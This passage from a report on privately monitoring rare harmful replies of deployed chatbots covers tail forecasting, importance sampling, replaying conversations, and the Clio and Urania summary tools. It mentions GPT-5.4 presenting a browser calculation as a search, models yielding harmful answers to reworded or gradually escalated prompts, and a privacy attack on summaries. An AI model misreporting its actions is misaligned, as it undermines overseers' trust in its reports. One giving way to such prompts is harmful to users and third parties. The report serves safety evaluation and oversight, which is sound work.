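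The method does not work for new kinds of failure. If people discover a trick next week that gets the model to write poison recipes, the scores of those replies will be unrelated to how this week's counts declined between scores of 0.80 and 0.95.

Most methods for fitting tails need individual scores, not bin counts. Tang, Wang and Li (2025), in *Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index*, propose one that adds noise for privacy. They fit a generalised Pareto tail to the largest observations and use it to convert each observation's excess over the threshold to a number between 0 and 1. They then add Laplace noise to these numbers and convert them back into synthetic excesses. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval for γ. In simulations with 500 to 2,000 observations, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from two standard methods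 often had lower coverage.

An analyst cannot yet use the method to publish a harm tail privately. It requires a positive γ, which rules out raw harm scores. Transforming each score s to 1/(1 − s) would turn the bounded tail in the example into a heavy one, but a score of exactly 1 would become infinite. The privacy proof assumes that the analyst already knows the tail's parameters or estimates them from separate data that needs no protection. The proof protects one observation rather than all 1,000 replies from one person. It also covers only each set of synthetic excesses, but the published interval includes an estimate of γ calculated from the original data without noise.

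### Forecasting from tests

Developers can also look for rare failures by testing the model, which uses no privacy budget if the prompts don't come from users. A tester can ask the same question thousands of times and find out how close the model is to failing, even if it rarely fails.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on this. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows a certain behaviour. They convert p to a score,

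ψ = −log(−log p),

which has no upper limit as p approaches 1. They then assume that, among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest cover roughly the range from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, and the line can be extended to one in 100,000.

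They tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts are accurate enough to help decide where to test more, but a factor of ten in either direction is a large error for a safety claim. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of *any* harmful answer would have required far more computing.

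Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model.

A harmful reply counts as one thousandth if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give it. The average over all samples, with harmless replies counting as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful reply.

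They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording of the question. Their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were probably rewordings of questions that were also in the test set.

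Real users bring less familiar prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the 2025 forecast to predict the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that this can happen because a line fitted to common prompts cannot reveal a rare kind of prompt missing from the test set. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test set of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred.

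Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically cut it by a factor of about three. This is promising, but the forecast still depends on what the developer thought to include in training.

Replaying real conversations avoids much of the guesswork about prompts. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the old model's last reply with one from a new model, and graded the result. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was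 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service, which better engineering could reduce. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, or about 100 replies in the invented week. The method also requires stored conversations. A company that has deleted its own could replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data.

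### What the harmful replies were about

A histogram can show some information about the content of replies if the company chooses the categories in advance. The grader could sort every reply by both score and type of harm, such as self-harm, weapons or fraud, without increasing the noise per cell. But the company can't list harms that nobody has thought of, and finding those requires a summary of the text.

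Anthropic's tool Clio has a language model describe each conversation, for example by its topic. Clio turns the descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar conversations close together, then groups them with a standard clustering method. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters from broad to narrow.

Besides dropping small clusters, Clio instructs the models to leave personal details out of the descriptions and summaries, and a final check removes any summary that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right broad category. They also checked results from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. However, the attack that Annamalai and colleagues tested on synthetic medical chats recovered the target's medical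 history in up to 65% of cases.

Google's Urania produces similar summaries with a formal privacy guarantee by adding noise to the cluster centres, cluster sizes and keyword counts. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. Each conversation is given up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The model that writes the summaries receives only the most frequent keywords, so it can't repeat a private detail from a conversation, whatever its instructions.

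Liu and colleagues built a simplified copy of Clio to compare with Urania, because Anthropic hadn't released Clio's code. They ran both on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The ε totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε per conversation | Share of topics found |
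|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The strictest setting loses nearly all the topics, even though its total ε of 5 is a weak privacy guarantee by the standards of the earlier sections. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the weakest and strictest noisy settings. Google's image study later used Urania with a far smaller ε.

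Language models nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the Clio copy's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 in another test. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would mind this loss of detail more than the language models did.

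Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, tested privacy on sets of 100 synthetic conversations. Half the sets included one sensitive conversation about health, and an attacker tried to identify those sets from the summaries. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but with only 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance. Urania's proof is a better reason to trust it, although the proof covers each conversation separately, not everything from one user.

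Both Clio and Urania can lose rare topics. Clio drops small clusters. Urania may not give a rare topic its own cluster centre, in which case the topic's conversations join a larger neighbouring cluster whose summary omits them. If the topic does get a centre, its noisy count may fall below the threshold, or the keyword list may not contain the right word. When Liu and colleagues lowered ε for clustering from 10 to 8, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, which suggests that some kinds of conversation are lost before others.

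The company can reduce this problem by summarising only the tail. Suppose 2,000 of the week's replies, or 0.01%, are poison recipes. Clustering all the replies probably wouldn't separate them from other topics. But if they all score above 0.95, they make up 10% of the top bin, which is enough for a cluster of their own. Urania's guarantee would still hold, because whether a conversation passes the filter depends only on that conversation. A topic involving only three people would still be left out, as it should be under any formal guarantee.

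### Harm that builds up or spreads out

A histogram can't distinguish a conversation that scored 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 from one that scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The first may show a user gradually getting the model to produce a harmful reply, and the second a model that corrected itself. To tell them apart, the program has to examine the order of the replies before it aggregates their scores.

For example, the company could sort each person's worst conversation into one of four categories: no reply above 0.8, a harmful first reply, a harmful reply after a refusal, or a harmful reply after a gradual rise. Each person adds 1 to a single category, so at ε = 1 the noise on each count is only 1.4. To learn how long conversations take to go wrong, the company could similarly count people by the position of the first reply above 0.8.

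Replies that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as when a user asks ten ordinary chemistry questions whose answers together might explain how to make a weapon. To catch this, the grader has to score the whole conversation, or everything the person asked that week if the questions came in separate chats. That requires keeping the text for up to a week, which is harder to justify under data minimisation than scoring each reply and deleting it at once.

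Harm can also be spread over many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. Nothing stood out in the individual conversations, but Clio's clusters showed the pattern, and Anthropic banned the accounts. In a histogram of harm scores, each account would have looked harmless.

To measure this privately, the program has to link accounts before it counts them, using a fixed rule such as identical prompt templates. The amount of noise it needs depends on what it counts. If it counts the accounts in groups of at least 50, one account leaving a group of exactly 50 removes the whole group and lowers the count by 50, so the noise at ε = 1 has to be about 71 accounts. If it counts the groups instead, one account can change the result by only 1, and the noise is 1.4 groups. The published count would show that such networks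 exist, but banning them would require access to the accounts themselves, under the same kind of rules as the alerts.

### Matching the question to the access

Grading inside an enclave can reveal more than a finished histogram because the program can compare replies, link accounts or run a second grader while the text still exists. The published results still need noise. In an audited reading, named staff read a limited number of transcripts and an outsider checks the log. This reveals the most about each case but exposes the people in it, so the company should use it only where the other methods fail.

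| Question | Noisy histogram | Private text summary | Grading inside an enclave | Audited reading of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many replies score above 0.8? | Yes, precisely | Roughly, at best | Yes, precisely | Roughly, from a sample |
| Did one person receive a catastrophic reply? | No | Not with a formal guarantee | Only through a separate alert | Yes, if an alert or report points to it |
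| How common are failures too rare to count? | Only by extrapolation | No | Only by extrapolation | No, a random sample will miss them |
| What are the harmful replies about? | Only categories set in advance | Common topics | Any category set before the text is deleted | Yes, for the cases read |
| Why did the model give them? | No | Hints | It can test a specific explanation | Often |
| Did the harm build up over a conversation? | Only if scored that way beforehand | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
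| Are many accounts working together? | No | Sometimes, if the group is large | Yes, if the program may link accounts | Only after something links them |
| Are the grader's scores right? | No | Hints | A second grader can check | Yes, as far as the readers agree |
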